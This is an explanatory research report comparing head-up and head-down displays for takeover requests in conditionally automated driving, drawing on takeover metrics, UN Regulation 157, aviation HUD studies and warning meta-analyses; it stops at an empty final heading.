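# Head-up versus head-down displays for takeover requests in conditionally automated driving: reaction time and driving quality

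## Takeover requests, displays and measures of a takeover

In conditionally automated driving, the car does all the driving under set conditions, for example on a motorway below a certain speed, while the person in the driver's seat may read, type or watch a film. This is Level 3 on the scale set by the engineering society SAE International, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, which many ordinary cars offer, the car steers and brakes but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the car also monitors the road, and the driver only has to take over when the car reaches a limit. The signal to do so is called a takeover request.

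A takeover request usually has a visual part, a symbol or a few words telling the driver to take the wheel. A carmaker can put it in the driver's forward view on a head-up display (HUD), or lower down on a head-down display (HDD) such as the instrument panel or a centre-console screen. The few studies that directly compare the two positions disagree about whether drivers take over faster or drive more steadily with a HUD. A HUD might be expected to help because a driver reading it already faces the road. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what a driver does during a takeover and when researchers start and stop timing it.

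### A request seven seconds before a hazard

Take a car that is driving itself at 90 km/h on a motorway. A vehicle has broken down in its lane, and the car issues a takeover request 7 seconds before it would hit it. At 90 km/h the car covers 25 metres a second, so the request comes 175 metres out. Those 7 seconds are the time budget. Every second the driver spends putting down a phone costs another 25 metres, and the braking needed to stop short of the vehicle climbs steeply:

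| Driver starts braking after | Distance left | Steady deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 107 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 4 s | 75 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 5 s | 50 m | 6.3 m/s² |
| 6 s | 25 m | 12.5 m/s² |

The calculations assume that the car holds its speed until the driver acts. A car can brake at roughly 8 to 10 m/s² at most on dry asphalt, so the driver in the bottom row crashes unless there is room to swerve.

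Experiments commonly use a time budget of seven seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the scenario and what the researchers counted as a good outcome. They split the budget into the time the driver needs to take over and a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre. In the studies they tabulated, the takeover averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds. They also argue that outcomes improve as the budget grows past what the driver needs, then slowly worsen, because a request that comes far too early looks like a false alarm. This proposed curve is qualitative, and nobody has yet fitted numbers to it.

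### Where the displays sit

A car's HUD usually consists of a small projector in the dashboard that casts an image onto the windscreen or onto a separate clear pane in front of it. The glass reflects the light towards the driver's eyes. The driver sees a virtual image that seems to float a few metres ahead, around the front of the car, with the road visible through it. An augmented-reality HUD produces a larger image that appears farther away, so its graphics can line up with things on the road, such as an arrow that seems to lie on the lane the driver should move into.

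Head-down displays vary in position. The instrument panel sits behind the steering wheel, where the speedometer is. The centre-console screen, which mostly shows maps and music, sits lower and off to one side. In an illustrative mid-sized car, a HUD image 2.5 metres ahead and 25 cm below eye level lies about 6 degrees from straight ahead. An instrument panel 75 cm ahead and 25 cm down lies about 18 degrees away, and a console screen 70 cm ahead, 35 cm down and 35 cm to the side lies about 35 degrees away. A study that compares a HUD with a console screen therefore tests a much larger difference in angle than one that compares it with the instrument panel, and an advantage over the console screen is only weak evidence of an advantage over the panel. Theories of attention give further reasons why the angle might or might not matter, and much also depends on where the driver was looking before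 the request.

### What the driver does

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) describe the takeover as a series of stages: perceiving the signal, interpreting it, choosing a response, returning hands and feet to the controls, and acting.

In the example, the driver is typing on a phone when the request comes. The driver first has to notice the request by sight, sound or touch, then look away from the phone and put it down. The driver looks up at the road and takes hold of the wheel, sees the broken-down vehicle, checks the mirror and decides between braking and changing lane. The driver then brakes or steers, and needs a few more seconds to settle into the new lane at a steady speed. These steps overlap, and some drivers grab the wheel before they know why they need it.

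*Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, a 2021 review of 71 papers by Cao, Zhou and colleagues, groups the steps of a takeover into orientation, initiation and execution, and lists the intervals that researchers time in each. During orientation, they record how soon the driver's eyes leave the non-driving task and first rest on the road. During initiation, they record when the driver first glances at the side mirror, puts hands on the wheel, and makes the first real steering or braking input. During execution, they record how long the lane change takes. They measure all of these times from the takeover request.

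The position of a display can plausibly help drivers notice a takeover request and look up sooner. If the display also shows information about the hazard, it might help them decide what to do faster, but it has no obvious way to shorten the time they take to put down a phone.

### Measuring how fast

Takeover time is usually the main measure reported. The international standard ISO 21959 defines it as the interval from the start of the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers differ on when manual driving starts. According to Liang and colleagues, some end the measurement at the first sign that the driver is physically back at the controls, such as a hand on the wheel or a press of the button that activates manual driving, while others wait for a deliberate steering or braking input.

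Even researchers who wait for a deliberate input use different thresholds. The most common is 2 degrees of steering-wheel angle or 10% of brake-pedal travel, but Cao and colleagues found steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees and brake thresholds from 0.036% to 10%. A driver who turns the wheel at a steady 10 degrees per second reaches 2 degrees after 0.2 seconds and 10 degrees after 1 second, so two laboratories could report times 0.8 seconds apart for the same takeover.

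The choice of threshold matters little within one experiment, since both displays face the same one, but raw reaction times cannot be compared across experiments. Thirty of the 71 papers timed when drivers switched off the automation, and 25 timed the first manoeuvre. Cao and colleagues give the switch-off time a separate name, notification response time. Button-press times need particular care because a display could well get drivers to press the button sooner without getting them to steer any sooner.

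A request is missed when the driver does not respond within the time budget. Missed requests have no takeover time, so they drop out of the results unless researchers count them separately. Suppose 20 drivers use each of two displays. With the first, all 20 respond, in 3.0 seconds on average. With the second, 18 respond, in 2.8 seconds on average, and two never respond. The second display has the shorter average takeover time, although it is clearly the worse one.

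### Measuring how well

Takeover quality is a family of measures, and studies pick different members of it.

Time to collision is the distance to the hazard divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Researchers usually report the smallest value reached during the takeover, and a larger minimum counts as safer.

Maximum resultant acceleration captures how violent the manoeuvre was. With a_x as the acceleration along the car's direction of travel (braking included) and a_y as the sideways acceleration, it is

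a_max = the largest value over time of √(a_x² + a_y²)

A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² while cornering at 3 m/s² has a resultant acceleration of 5 m/s². This measure is useful because the tyres have to supply the force for both braking and cornering, and the car becomes unstable as that force nears the limit of grip. Cao and colleagues mistakenly call the resultant a geometric mean, which would be zero for a driver who brakes as hard as possible in a straight line.

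Lane deviation is how far the car strays from the middle of its lane. Researchers most often measure it as the standard deviation of the car's lateral position, which 19 of the 71 papers used. This measure is suitable for takeovers on an open road. When the driver has to change lanes, it mostly reflects the lane change itself, unless researchers start measuring after the change.

Steering activity covers the spread of steering-wheel angles and the rate of steering reversals. A reversal is a turn of at least a set size in one direction followed by an equal turn back. Many reversals suggest that the driver is overcorrecting.

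Some researchers instead draw an ideal path around the hazard and measure how closely the driven path matches it. This gives one number for the whole manoeuvre, but that number depends on which path the researchers choose as ideal. A cautious driver who brakes to a stop in lane may score badly if the ideal path is a smooth lane change.

A fast takeover can still be a poor one, and speed and quality can even conflict. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds on average when they had a 5-second budget and in 2.89 seconds when they had 7 seconds, yet the experimenters recommended at least 7 seconds. Under time pressure people tend to overreact, braking hard or swerving before they check the mirror. Quality measures can also mislead when used on their own. Liang and colleagues cite the objection that drivers often achieve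 a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable for the people in the car and, on a busy motorway, bad for the driver behind. A display that shortens reaction time by half a second is therefore an improvement only if the steering and braking afterwards are no worse.

### How long takeovers take

The broadest figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In the example, a driver taking the average time would act about 68 metres after the request, with 107 metres left.

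Average takeover times hide a long tail of slow responses, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions occur in that tail. They also note that their meta-analysis covered takeover time but not quality. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators; five of the 129 used a real car. The meta-analysis counted braking, steering or a button press as a takeover, so the 2.72-second average combines different measures.

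The comparisons that Zhang and colleagues made within single experiments, where only one thing changed, are more useful here. They regard a difference of 1 second as strong and 0.5 seconds as moderate.

| What changed | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
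| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Some request, against none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

\* Five or fewer experiments.

Several of these factors matter when comparing a HUD with an HDD. Practice alone makes drivers a second faster, so if every participant used the instrument panel first and the HUD second, the HUD would appear a second better regardless of its position. A sound experiment therefore has to vary the order or give each driver only one display. Holding a phone adds more than a second, which no display can easily remove.

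Sound is probably the biggest complication, because a chime reaches the driver wherever they are looking and leaves less for the visual message to do. It is unclear how much sound helps. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 1.41 seconds rests on a handful of experiments. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, also reported in Liang and colleagues' tables, adding sound to a visual request saved only about 0.45 seconds, from 2.56 to 2.11 for drivers in a phone conversation and from 2.42 to 1.97 for drivers watching a video. Zhang and colleagues' cruder statistical model also associated sound and vibration with shorter takeover times, while the presence of a visual element made no significant difference. Their coding ignored where the visual element was, so the model doesn't test display position, but it suggests that an experiment with a loud chime is unlikely to find a large effect of position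 on takeover time.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Simulator researchers can design a takeover request however they like, but carmakers in much of the world must follow the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It sets the approval rules for "automated lane keeping systems", which are in practice Level 3 systems for motorways. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h. The amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, provided that a system going faster than 60 km/h can change lane by itself when it has to make an emergency stop.

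The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The demand must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and the visual signal must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Within 4 seconds the system must escalate the demand, which from then on must include a vibration or other touch signal unless the car is standing still. The automation keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started, though it may begin at once if there is a severe failure. The car then switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², either in its own lane or, if it can get there, in a safer place such as the hard shoulder.

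An indication that the system is active must be near the driver's line of sight to the road and easy to perceive in peripheral vision, and it must change when a demand begins, for instance by flashing or turning a different colour. The text gives the instrument cluster and the steering wheel rim as examples, both head-down locations, but permits an equally perceptible design instead. It therefore neither requires nor rules out a HUD.

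Two other provisions concern where the driver looks. When the demand starts, the system must suspend any film or game on the car's own screens, which alerts a driver who is looking at them but not one absorbed in a phone. If a driver responds simply by taking hold of the wheel, the automation disengages only once the system has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example because the gaze is mainly on the road ahead. A driver reading a HUD faces almost the same way as one studying the road, so the check would presumably pass that driver sooner than one reading a console screen, even if the driver had taken in nothing beyond the image.

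The legal timing rules also show how harsh the 7-second example is. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At a steady 90 km/h, that means 10 seconds of travel plus the braking distance, or about 330 metres, compared with 175 in the example. When the hazard is unexpected, like the broken-down vehicle, the car must issue the demand on detecting it and must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle by itself. The minimum detection range at 90 km/h is 75 metres, or 3 seconds of travel, so the regulation cannot depend on the driver to prevent that crash. Simulator studies commonly leave the driver to avoid the hazard, so the collisions they record are best read as a measure of how well people cope under pressure and do not predict crash rates in approved cars.

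### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Few drivers will encounter Level 3 takeover requests on the road soon. Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first carmakers to sell Level 3 in Europe, and both have stepped back from it in 2026. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in November that BMW is not offering its system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, though development continues. The same month, Mercedes dropped Level 3 from its new cars in the United States and paused development, according to Auto24's Ukrainian report *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*, which attributes the decision to technology too limited for real conditions. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, also describes both companies as leaving Level 3 for the time being.

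Stellantis, the group that owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, then shelved it without selling any. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that analysts at Mobility Global attribute the general retreat from Level 3 to systems that work in too few places, cost too much and get too little use. All three companies have moved their effort to advanced Level 2 systems, where the driver has to keep watching the road.

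## Why the position of a display might matter

In the illustrative car, a HUD image sits about 6 degrees from straight ahead, the instrument panel about 18 and the console screen about 35. The argument for the HUD is that, with a smaller angle, the driver's eyes travel less, refocus less and stay closer to the road. The argument against it is that a message in front of the road can hold the driver's attention or hide the hazard, and that the angles may not matter to a driver looking at a phone. Most of the early evidence comes from aviation. Manufacturers were building HUDs for military aircraft by 1960, but carmakers only began to consider them widely around 1985.

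### A shorter trip for the eyes

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Information Access Effort*, describe how the effort of looking from one thing to another grows with the angle between them. Up to about 3 degrees, people can see both without moving their eyes. Up to 20 or 25 degrees, an eye movement is enough. Beyond that, the head must also turn, and the effort rises steeply. A driver watching the road could therefore check the HUD or the instrument panel by moving only the eyes, but would have to turn their head to see the console screen. If so, the HUD should clearly outperform the console screen but only slightly outperform the panel.

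Their own experiment did not support the curve. Students wearing an augmented-reality headset judged numbers that appeared 2, 16, 32 or 50 degrees to one side, and response times did not differ reliably with distance. Errors rose between 2 and 16 degrees but not beyond, apparently because people turned their heads to look straight at the more distant numbers. Warden and colleagues suspect that people avoid head movements because of the physical effort, not the time. If so, drivers would check a console screen less often, but this matters little once a chime has prompted them to look.

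Gish and Staplin (1995), in *Human Factors Aspects of Using Head Up Displays in Automobiles*, a review for the US road safety agency, estimated that HUDs shorten response time by 0.25 to 1 second. They warned that this advantage may appear only with low workload, simple displays and moderate light. Most of the car display studies they describe found a smaller advantage. In a 1991 study by Kiefer, drivers spent 0.144 seconds less on each speedometer check with a HUD, counting the look away from the road, the reading and the look back. Inuzuka and colleagues, also in 1991, found that drivers recognised a speed reading about 0.1 seconds sooner with a HUD, in a test of only six men.

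Drivers also look at a HUD more often. In 1993, Sprenger counted 143 glances to a head-up speedometer and 88 to one in the dashboard, so shorter glances do not necessarily mean more time watching the road.

### Less refocusing

The eye has to refocus when it moves between a near display and the distant road. The focus required, in dioptres, is 1 divided by the distance in metres. An instrument panel about 0.8 metres from the eye requires 1.3 dioptres, a HUD image at 2.5 metres requires 0.4, and the road far ahead requires almost none. The change in focus from the panel to the road is therefore about three times the change from the HUD to the road.

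Young people gain little from this. Gish and Staplin describe experiments in which viewers with an average age of about 22 responded before their eyes had finished refocusing, though the symbols may have been large enough to read while blurred. The timing of refocusing is also hard to measure. When Del Águila-Carrasco, Esteve-Taboada and colleagues (2017) analysed the same near-to-far responses by different methods in *Amplitude, Latency, and Peak Velocity in Accommodation and Disaccommodation Dynamics*, their estimates of the delay before the eye began to refocus differed by as much as 0.15 seconds, which is as large as the whole saving Kiefer measured.

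Older drivers have more to gain from a HUD because people lose nearly all their ability to refocus by 50 to 55, according to the clinical review *Assessment and Clinical Classification of Accommodative Dysfunctions in Non-presbyopic Patients*. A 60-year-old driver may have to look at the panel through the lower part of their glasses. Gish and Staplin cite two studies in which recognition slowed when the image was closer than 2.5 metres, which they attribute to older drivers' slower refocusing. However, Kiefer found in 1990 that older drivers did not benefit more from a HUD than younger ones.

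Two simulated flight experiments in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (Wickens and Ververs, 1998) give a rough idea of how much refocusing contributes to the advantage of head-up displays. In the first, 20 pilots saw the instruments and the outside scene on one monitor, so they did not have to refocus. They spotted other aircraft in 2.90 seconds with the instruments head-up and 3.50 seconds with them head-down, a difference of 0.60 seconds. In the second, 24 pilots looked between a scene about 3 metres away and head-down instruments at 65 centimetres, and the head-up advantage was only slightly larger, at 0.66 seconds. The two simulations differed in other ways as well, and Wickens and Ververs do not try to separate refocusing from eye travel, but nothing in these results suggests that refocusing contributed more than eye travel.

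### Noticing the message with the road in view

People notice a change more easily near the point they are looking at. Gish and Staplin cite design guidelines that put high-priority visual warnings within 15 degrees of the line of sight. For a driver watching the road, a HUD at 6 degrees is within that limit and a panel at 18 degrees is just outside it. In the second flight experiment, pilots responded 0.71 seconds faster to changed instructions when the instruments were head-up.

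However, a head-up position cannot make up for a faint image. In the first experiment, pilots responded to those instructions more slowly with the HUD than with the head-down display. The HUD's symbols were sometimes only 6% brighter than the scene behind them, while the head-down symbols, on a black background, had contrast ratios of at least 80 to 1.

The idea that a driver can read a HUD and watch the road at once is the weakest part of the case for HUDs. Neisser and Becklen showed in 1975 that people following one of two superimposed videos missed unexpected events in the other. In 1993, McCann, Foyle and Johnston found that pilots took about 1.25 seconds to respond when a cue and its target were both on the HUD or both on the runway, but 1.40 seconds when the cue was on the HUD and the target on the runway. Moving attention from the HUD to the runway added roughly 0.15 seconds even though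 the two images overlapped.

### Attention tunnelling and the evidence from aircraft

If drivers have to shift their attention from the HUD to the scene, they may fail to do so. Gish and Staplin call this cognitive capture, and this report calls it attention tunnelling. The classic example is a 1980 simulator study by Fischer, Haines and Price, in which a wide-body aircraft taxied onto the runway as pilots came in to land. Pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to react with a HUD and 1.75 seconds with ordinary instruments. Two of the eight pilots never saw the aircraft while using the HUD, and the experimenters scored them at 6 seconds, the time it was visible. When Weintraub, Haines and Randle staged a similar event in 1985, six of eight pilots missed it.

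These results rest on very few observations of a rare event, and results for other tasks differ. In *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000) pooled all the studies they could find that compared the same information head-up and head-down. The HUD was better for most tasks, except holding a flight path in cruise and detecting events during final approach, where detection was worse only if the events were entirely unexpected. They also found that a HUD worked better when its symbols lined up with things outside, such as an outline drawn over the runway. According to Warden and colleagues, the meta-analysis covered cars as well as aircraft, and the HUD helped most when people had to combine the display with the scene. Drivers have to do this with an arrow pointing at a free lane, but not with a message that says only "take over".

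The finding about unexpected events probably favours the HUD in a takeover, because the request warns the driver that something is wrong. The stopped vehicle ahead is then less of a surprise than the aircraft on the runway was, but a motorcycle overtaking in the next lane could still surprise the driver.

A newer flight study, *Pilots’ Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), shows both sides of the trade-off. Twelve airline and test pilots flew three emergencies in an Airbus A320 simulator, once with a HUD and once without, and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

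| Scenario | Workload, HUD / head-down | Response time, HUD / head-down |
|---|---|---|
| Wind-shear warning | 35.6 / 36.3 | 3.56 s / 3.61 s |
| Engine fire | 36.5 / 44.8* | 3.98 s / 3.57 s* |
| Landing-gear fault | 42.7 / 44.3 | 5.42 s / 4.69 s* |

\* Statistically significant difference.

Average workload was lower with the HUD in all three scenarios, but the difference was significant only in the engine fire. The abstract contradicts these detailed results, reporting a significant difference in every scenario except the engine fire. Pilots also flew more accurately with the HUD. After the engine fire, they strayed 1.22 degrees from the glide path with the HUD and 1.89 degrees without it.

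The engine-fire message appeared on a separate alert screen, so the slower responses are not evidence against showing a takeover request on a HUD. Pilots looking through the HUD had farther to turn to see the message, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the delay to that turn and the shift of attention. If they are right, the study mainly shows that people take longer to notice an alert when they are looking elsewhere. But every pilot flew without the HUD in the morning and with it in the afternoon, so fatigue could also have slowed responses in the HUD flights, and practice could have improved them.

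Research on aircraft HUDs is also an imperfect guide to cars. Gish and Staplin point out that pilots usually look at open sky with few objects, rely on their instruments for most of their information, and have long training with HUDs. Drivers must watch a crowded scene directly. *Are Warnings Suitable for Presentation in Head-Up Display?* (Niu, Gao and Shi, 2024) calls the effectiveness of HUDs controversial even for warnings in manually driven cars.

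Gish and Staplin also report that Sojourner and Antin found no tunnelling in simulated driving. Drivers responded to cues in the scene 0.44 seconds faster with a head-up speedometer than with a head-down one. Those drivers were expecting cues, so the result fits the meta-analysis.

### Clutter in front of the road

A HUD can also hide a hazard physically, because its light adds to the light from the scene. Okabayashi, Sakata and Hatada tested this in 1991 by asking people to identify letters seen through a simulated HUD. People identified 80% of the letters correctly when the HUD was blank, and 70% when half its dots were lit at random and the lit areas were 1.3 times as bright as the background. When the lit areas were 3 times as bright, the score fell to 10%. It recovered to only about 50% when the image and the letters moved relative to each other, as they would in a bend. Gish and Staplin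 worry especially about night driving, because the usual recommendation after dark is for the HUD to be 4 times as bright as the background.

Half a screen of random dots is an extreme test. A symbol of hands on a steering wheel covers far less of the road, but small additions can still matter. Wickens and Ververs found that irrelevant instruments on the display made pilots slower to detect both changes on the display and helicopters outside. Dimming the irrelevant items removed the delay in detecting helicopters. A carmaker could likewise dim the speed and navigation graphics during a takeover.

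The scene behind a HUD can also interfere with reading the display. *Effect of background scene complexity and field dependence on the legibility* (1995) reports that, in an experiment, a HUD became harder to read as the scene behind it grew more complex, though less so when the image lay over the road surface. Ward and Parkes, in *Head-up displays and their automotive application*, had already listed such interference among the safety issues for cars, along with tunnelling and the novelty of the display, and urged carmakers to introduce HUDs cautiously.

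### Multiple resources theory

All of this assumes a driver who is looking more or less forward. A Level 3 driver may be typing, and then the question is which signals can get through. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, argues that people do not have one pool of attention to share between tasks. They have several partly separate ones, divided in four ways:

- perceiving and thinking, as against choosing and making a response
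- spatial material, as against words
- hearing, as against vision
- focal vision, which reads text and recognises symbols, as against ambient vision, which senses movement and orientation across the whole visual field

Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same resources. In a simple version of the model, each task adds 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and each of the four divisions on which the tasks overlap adds another point, for a total between 0 and 8.

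Typing a message scores 2 for difficulty and noticing a request scores 1, so every signal starts at 3. A written request on the instrument panel competes with typing on all four counts and scores 7. A chime shares only the perceptual stage and scores 4. A light flashing at the edge of vision shares that stage and the visual sense but leaves focal vision free for the phone, so it scores 5. The theory therefore favours signals in peripheral vision, although ambient vision can register only a flash or a change, not what it means.

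A written request scores 7 on either a HUD or the panel because the simple model has no term for the angle between two things. Any benefit from moving the words up must come from less eye travel or easier detection, rather than from freeing a separate resource.

Wickens intends the model to rank designs rather than predict times, and says it matters mainly when the combined tasks overload the person. In a driving simulator, a modified version accounted for 98% of the variation in drivers' responses to unexpected hazards across nine combinations of road and display. It did not predict lane keeping, partly because drivers can use ambient vision to hold the lane while glancing down. Lane deviation may therefore be a poor measure for detecting an effect of display position.

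### How much of 2.5 seconds position could change

Suppose a driver is typing on a phone held about 50 degrees below straight ahead when a chime sounds and a message appears on the instrument panel. The driver steers 2.5 seconds later. The reading time below comes from Sprenger's study, in which the median look lasted 0.71 seconds at a dashboard speedometer and 0.62 seconds at a head-up display. The other durations are assumptions chosen to fit the 2.5-second total.

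| Step | Time taken | Clock at end | Saving with a HUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the chime and leave the phone | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | None |
| Raise head and eyes to the panel | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | None; the HUD is higher up |
| Read the message | 0.7 s | 1.5 s | About 0.1 s |
| Look from the panel to the road | 0.2 s | 1.7 s | A few hundredths of a second |
| See the hazard, decide and steer | 0.8 s | 2.5 s | None |

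The timeline is plausible given how drivers behave. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) cites simulator studies in which drivers first looked at the road within about 2 seconds of the request. In the paper's own study on public roads, where a tone came with a message on the instrument panel, only 8% of drivers' gaze was on the road after 1 second.

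The time savings add up to a little over 0.1 seconds, close to the 0.144 seconds Kiefer found was saved on a full speedometer check, including any refocusing. A car at 90 km/h travels about 3.6 metres in 0.144 seconds. Sprenger's HUD showed digits and his dashboard a dial, so even the small gain in reading time may not come from the display's position.

In other cases the saving is smaller still. A driver who has learnt what the chime means may look straight at the road, so the position of the message makes no difference. The hands may be slower than the eyes, especially when they hold a phone. If they do not reach the wheel until 2.3 seconds, seeing the hazard a tenth of a second sooner does not help. The saving could be as large as 0.9 seconds only if the driver read the HUD and sized up the hazard at the same time, which the switching experiments make unlikely.

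Without a chime, the first step can take far longer than all the others together. When the driver is looking at a phone, the instrument panel is about 32 degrees away and the HUD about 44, so a silent flash on the panel is closer to the driver's line of sight. A driver who never looks up gains nothing from a HUD and may do worse with one.

Suppose a driver does look up, glancing at the road at regular intervals, and during each glance always notices a request on the HUD but notices one on the panel half the time. If the driver has 7 seconds to take over and needs about 2 seconds to act, the driver has to notice the request within 5 seconds.

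| Driver glances up every | Notices in time, HUD | Notices in time, panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 100% | 97% |
| 2 s | 100% | 81% |
| 5 s | 100% | 50% |
| 20 s | 25% | 13% |
| 60 s | 8% | 4% |

The one-in-two chance is an invented figure, and drivers would be more likely to notice a bright flashing panel. But the pattern holds for any chance between 0 and 1. The HUD helps most when the driver looks up about once in the time available, because a driver who looks up constantly will also notice the panel, and one absorbed in a film will miss both displays.

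### Testable predictions

A head-up display should help most when the takeover request is silent, the driver looks up every few seconds, and the head-down screen is far from the driver's view of the road, as a console screen is. The benefit should be mostly fewer missed requests, which average takeover times leave out.

When the takeover request comes with a chime and the head-down display is the instrument panel, a head-up display should shorten takeover time by about a tenth of a second or not at all. An effect that small is hard to detect. If the difference between a driver's two takeover times has a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds, detecting an average gain of 0.14 seconds with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 196 drivers, each using both displays. Given these mechanisms, a study of 30 or 40 people would be expected to find no difference under these conditions, and such a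 result does little to rule out a small benefit.

Moving the message to a HUD should help more when the message points to something in the scene than when it says only "take over". If tunnelling matters, drivers using a HUD should do worse on hazards the request does not mention. An experiment could test this by having a car come up from behind in the next lane just as the request appears. Drivers using the HUD might take the wheel just as quickly but check the mirror later or pull out with less room, which would worsen takeover quality without changing takeover time.

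## Warnings in manually driven cars: head-up against head-down

Researchers have also tested where to show urgent warnings to drivers of ordinary cars, such as a warning that the car in front is braking. Niu and colleagues combined 33 articles on HUD warnings in four meta-analyses. They compared HUD warnings, alone or combined with other signals, against head-down warnings, sounds, touch signals such as a vibrating seat, and combinations without a HUD.

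Drivers reacted faster to a HUD warning on its own than to a head-down warning. HUD warnings had no general advantage over sounds, and drivers reacted more slowly to HUD warnings than to touch signals. The first result agrees with the aviation meta-analysis by Fadden and colleagues, in which HUDs were better for most tasks. Multiple resources theory would predict the other two, since a driver watching the road is already using vision heavily.

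Niu and colleagues found that HUD warnings did better than other types when the situation was not critical, and when the icon showed the specific hazard, such as a pedestrian, rather than a plain exclamation mark. They also examined whether a non-driving task made a difference, but did not highlight a benefit related to it. One plausible reason for the first result is that in an emergency drivers brake for the hazard itself without reading anything. If that carries over to takeovers, a HUD should help more with a planned handover before a motorway exit than with a broken-down vehicle 7 seconds ahead. Both comparisons are between HUD warnings and other types in general, so they don't show that position made the difference.

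### How to read a pooled effect size

Experiments on warnings time different responses in different simulators, so a meta-analysis cannot simply average their seconds. Researchers first divide each difference by how much response times vary between drivers. A common version is Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average response times in the two conditions, s is their pooled standard deviation, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. Suppose 20 drivers with a head-down warning respond in 1.2 seconds on average, 20 others with a HUD respond in 1.0 seconds, and the standard deviation is 0.4 seconds. The difference is half a standard deviation, J is 0.98, and g is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a g of 0.49, a randomly chosen HUD driver would respond faster than a randomly chosen head-down driver about 64% of the time.

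The pooled figure is a weighted average of these values. Its 95% interval shows how precisely the average is known, and if the interval includes zero, the average effect is not statistically significant. The variance of the true effect across experiments is written τ². If it is large, the average may describe few of the individual experiments well.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers’ Response Time*, used this method on 308 studies from 60 articles published between 1990 and 2021. They adjusted for some results coming from the same drivers. Drivers used a real car in three of the articles. In the table, a positive g means that drivers responded faster to the signal named first.

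| Comparison | Pooled g (95% interval) | τ² |
|---|---|---|
| Sound against no warning | 0.98 (0.34 to 1.61)* | 0.88 |
| Touch against no warning | 0.77 (0.22 to 1.32)* | 0.72 |
| Visual against no warning | 0.83 (−0.50 to 2.16) | 0.85 |
| Touch against visual | 0.74 (0.11 to 1.37)* | 0.92 |
| Sound against visual | 0.42 (−0.12 to 0.97) | 1.18 |
| Sound and touch against sound | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72)* | 0.20 |
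| Visual and sound against sound | 0.37 (−0.34 to 1.08) | 0.64 |
| All three against sound and touch | 0.26 (−0.25 to 0.77) | 0.12 |

\* Statistically significant.

Zhu and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from visual warnings. The estimated benefit was larger than for touch warnings, but its interval was much wider, so the data are compatible with both a large benefit and none.

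On average, drivers reacted faster to touch warnings than to visual ones, but the effect varied between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.96 (τ² = 0.92). If the true effects follow a normal distribution, drivers would react faster to visual warnings in roughly a fifth of settings. Display position could explain part of that variation. Zhu and colleagues recorded where each visual warning appeared, but had too few studies to analyse position and left it to future work.

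The last row is the closest to a takeover request in an approved Level 3 car, which often uses all three signals. Adding the visual signal to the other two gave a small, non-significant gain. Moving a display can only change the visual signal's contribution to the response.

The race model, one of the explanations Zhu and colleagues discuss for faster responses to combined signals, gives an idea of how much time moving the display might save when a sound accompanies the visual warning. In this model, each signal is processed in its own channel, and the driver responds to whichever finishes first. Suppose that sound alone and a visual signal alone each produce a response after 1.0 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. If the two channels are independent, the combined response takes 0.89 seconds on average. If moving the display cuts the visual response to 0.9 seconds,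 the combined response falls to 0.83 seconds, a saving of only about 0.06 seconds instead of 0.1. The slower the visual channel is compared with the sound, the smaller the saving in the combined response.

### Comparisons in seconds

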